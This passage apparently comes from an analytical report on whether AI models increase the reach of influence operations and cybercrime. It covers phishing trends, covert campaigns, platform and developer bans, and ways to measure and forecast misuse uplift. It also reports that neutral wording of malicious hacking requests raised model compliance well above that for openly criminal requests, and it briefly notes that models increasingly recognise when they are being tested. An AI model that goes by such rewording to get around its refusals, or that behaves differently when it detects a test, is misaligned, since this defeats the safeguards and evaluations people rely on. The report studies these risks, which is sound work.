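People expected chatbots to increase phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, as well as influence operations. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for an increase in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported attacks in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, writing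 the emails was probably not what limited it. These figures end in 2024, though, and slow adoption could also explain them.

The word "lasting" is the weak part of this explanation, because platforms that show people posts by strangers can give an audience to an account that hasn't built one. A model may help the account take advantage of that. The network of AI accounts on X had almost no followers but got views by replying to other people's posts, and AI-made YouTube channels have had nearly two billion views. The covert examples are modest so far, since a typical reply on X got only several dozen views.

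#### Operators are slow to adopt

Many operators had access to a capable model long before they used it well. The Russians behind the International Burke Institute had ChatGPT, but Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that one of their Telegram channels, American Observer, contained awkward English that a native speaker would be unlikely to write. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operators who used models more systematically. Some kept their instructions in files that Claude reused across hundreds of sessions, and one was preparing a course to teach others the method.

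The heaviest users of language models have not had the largest audiences so far, which suggests that slow adoption is not the main problem. The French agency, the Bangladeshi operator and the builders of the Malaysian platform based their operations on Claude, and Anthropic found little or no sign of a real audience for any of them. The operators of Dark Clark, which has the highest rating of any campaign OpenAI has disrupted, used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports.

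Someone who expects the gap to close could reasonably reply that these heavy users had no good way to distribute their material. Nobody has yet reported on an operator with both a large existing audience and thorough automation. But this reply again makes distribution the main constraint.

Slow adoption explains the lack of successful conversational bots better than it explains the low reach of AI-written articles. Operators have been publishing such articles since at least 2023, so they have had time to find readers. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders in conversation only began in October 2025. As of September 2026, Google had not seen interactive bots succeed in a live campaign, but operators had had less than a year to build on models that good. The lack of observed success is therefore weaker evidence about fleets of AI personas than about articles.

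#### Safeguards and bans work

Storm-1516 is probably weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. Its operators very likely use models that no developer can monitor, and its stories spread further than those of most operations that used ChatGPT. But people probably wrote the stories that spread, and hardly anybody shared the articles that the unmonitored models produced.

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi is evidence that model refusals don't explain low reach. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the campaign went ahead and still found almost no audience. Operators can also switch between products. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that they may use different models for different parts of their work, so a ban by one company may stop only part of an operation.

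Safeguards seem to matter more for openly criminal work than for propaganda, which is harder to refuse because the requests often look innocuous. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with requests about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Across all the models, 5.6% of responses contained material that was ready to use or better, compared with 22.5% for models altered to remove their safety training.

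Bans by social media platforms probably limit reach more than bans by AI developers, because platform bans remove the accounts that distribute the posts. X removed 73% of the Operation Overload posts that researchers sampled from the second quarter of 2025. Moderation is therefore one reason distribution is scarce. If platforms moderate less, covert campaigns could reach more people even without better models, so forecasters should state how much moderation they assume.

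#### Successes go unseen

Outside investigators have found campaigns that reached more people than most of those in developers' reports, so the reports miss some successes. The press can also cover a successful operation without identifying its source. Peruvian and Polish outlets covered the forged message to schools in Lima in the spring of 2026, months before OpenAI connected it to Dark Clark. NPR notes that the October disclosures gave details of campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia.

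Flagged content is a poor measure of how much AI-written text is on social media, because readers often can't tell that a model wrote a comment and have no reason to flag an ordinary political opinion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading, but this is weak evidence that little AI-written text goes undetected.

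A successful influence operation is more likely to go unnoticed in private than in public. Any of the million people who see a public campaign might report it, and some may be journalists or researchers, but an operator who talks to 30 people who think they know him may never be discovered. Unseen successes are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of large public audiences, though they do leave the effect of private persuasion uncertain.

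Investigators can also record successes that did not happen. In October 2024, OpenAI rated the Russian operation Stop News Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. When OpenAI looked at Stop News again in 2025, the operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but there was no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

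### From test scores to forecasts

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models do on tests and how useful or dangerous they are in practice. Tests can overstate a model's abilities if the questions were in its training data, or understate them if the testers did not elicit its best performance. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

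The review found that AI was often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments on manipulation, but that evidence of widespread or effective use outside the laboratory was limited. It suggests that this is because distributing content often costs more than generating it, people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in a survey, and they also hear competing views. The review's evidence dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't fully cover that year's debater experiments or include any campaigns from 2026. Those campaigns strengthen the point about distribution, but the later experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive than the review indicated.

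#### Compliance, accuracy and risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco argue that a capability evaluation measures only part of the risk. They say a full assessment requires identifying a way to misuse the model, then estimating how often people will do it and how much harm will follow. They demonstrated this by testing three models as assistants to hackers. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical jobs, using neutral wording as a real attacker might. They also wrote versions that revealed the malicious purpose, and compared both sets with openly criminal requests from HarmBench, an existing test.

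| Model | Complied with openly criminal requests | Complied when the purpose was clear | Complied with neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models would look fairly safe in a test based on the first column and dangerous in one based on the third. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that the risk was moderate. The models sped up techniques that hackers already knew, but they did not allow a dramatic increase in scale and were of limited use to complete novices.

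To estimate how many attackers will adopt a tool, they ask whether it cuts costs, lets operations grow, is easy to use and helps evade defences. Language models meet most of these criteria for influence operations, so the method would have correctly predicted wide adoption. To estimate harm, they ask who will use the tool, whether it makes something new possible, and whether it brings in new attackers. Writing comments in bulk is not new, but imitating an activist in dozens of conversations may be. The list doesn't include distribution, so anyone applying it to influence operations should also ask whether the operator can reach people.

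Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection to their approach that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testing widely would serve as an early warning. They accept that their list is incomplete but reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. The objection is stronger for persuasion than they allow. Experiments showed that AI had overtaken expert persuaders before anyone had documented a campaign that benefited from it, so a developer who had waited for evidence from campaigns would not have known this.

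#### Measuring help against a baseline

Mai and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared models' responses with what criminals could find without them. Experts helped them design a six-point scale on which a score of two meant information equivalent to a basic web search. They ran 20,088 differently configured evaluations five times each, and 67.5% of responses scored two or below. A model graded the responses and nobody tried to use them, so the study measured what models offered rather than how much it helped people.

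A similar test for influence operations would need a different baseline. The International Burke Institute filled its website largely by copying, so a test that compared a model with a person writing from scratch would exaggerate how much the model would help such an operator.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose trials with three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. If H is how well people do without the model and HAI is how well they do with it, then

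U = HAI / H

is the uplift ratio. A ratio of 1 means no help, and 5 means that people do five times as well.

At Musser's midpoints, a person writes 15 posts an hour without a model and reviews 90 an hour with one. If 75% of those are usable, the person ends up with 67.5 usable posts an hour, so U is 4.5. But the model alone could produce far more than 67.5 usable posts an hour, mixed with unusable ones. Comparing only people with and without the model would miss the option of publishing without a reviewer, which the operators of *DC Weekly* seem to have chosen.

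The ratio can mislead when the outcome is reach. An operator who goes from 2 readers to 10 has a ratio of 5, while one who goes from 100,000 to 150,000 has a ratio of 1.5 but gains 50,000 readers. Researchers should also report the number of readers gained.

#### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Human trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift:

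U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from models that researchers have already tested with people. For a new model, a developer would calculate the expected uplift from the model's benchmark scores and run another human trial if that uplift passed a threshold.

Nobody can yet estimate those weights for influence operations. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, eight on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats and one on hacking. The uplift ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, and some of the studies are very small.

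Researchers also can't run real disinformation campaigns, so they would have to use harmless substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want proof that success on a substitute predicts success on the real task, but one minimum standard they suggest is a correlation of 0.25. At that level, the substitute accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the real outcome (0.25² = 0.0625), which is too little to base a release decision on.

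The equation could work for production and still fail for reach, because no benchmark score contains information about an operator's followers. It would be better to forecast in two steps, using trials for the amount of material and platforms' data for the audience:

extra views = extra items published × real views per item on that channel

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lets one operator publish 400 posts a week from new accounts instead of 100, and that five real people see each post. The 300 extra posts add 1,500 views a week. Another operator uses the model to write better letters to editors and places two articles a week instead of one, with 3,000 readers each. The extra article adds 3,000 views. A test that counted posts would rank the first operator's gain higher, although the second operator gained twice as many views.

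Researchers could study the second use safely. They could ask volunteers to pitch articles on harmless subjects, give half of them a model, and have consenting editors judge the pitches without knowing which volunteers had one. The difference in acceptance rates would show how much a model helps an unknown writer get published, which is the main thing we don't know about the Iranian operation.

### A forecast that could turn out wrong

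The forecast that "AI could make influence operations more effective" can't be proved wrong, because it leaves out who would benefit, by how much and by when. A checkable forecast needs at least six parts. The example here uses the claim about AI personas, and its numbers are only suggestions.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A company that runs covert campaigns for clients and owns no news outlet |
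| Task | Running at least 100 AI personas that hold conversations with people |
| Distribution channel | X accounts that the company opens in 2027, with no followers at the start and no paid promotion |
| Outcome | At least 10,000 real users follow or reply to the personas within 90 days |
| Date | X or independent researchers document a case by 31 December 2027 |
| Comparison without AI | The personas attract at least twice as many real users per account as similar covert accounts run by people |

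Finding a comparison group is the hardest part, because few operators may still work without AI. X could use covert accounts it removed before 2022, but it would have to adjust for changes in how the platform recommends posts. It would also have to agree in advance to look for covert networks and publish what it found. Without that agreement, the forecast should be declared void, because the absence of a documented case might only mean that nobody had looked.

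Forecasters would then give a probability. Someone who believes distribution will remain the constraint might say 5%, and someone who expects AI swarms to succeed might say 40%. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no such case, the sceptic scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and the other forecaster scores 0.16. If there is one, the sceptic scores about 0.90 and the other forecaster scores 0.36.

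A single forecast could be right by luck, so forecasters would need to make many, covering different channels, countries and kinds of operator. They could also check whether capability evaluations improve their forecasts by each giving one probability before seeing a new model's test results and another afterwards. If the later probabilities scored no better over several years, developers would have good reason to replace those tests with more predictive ones.
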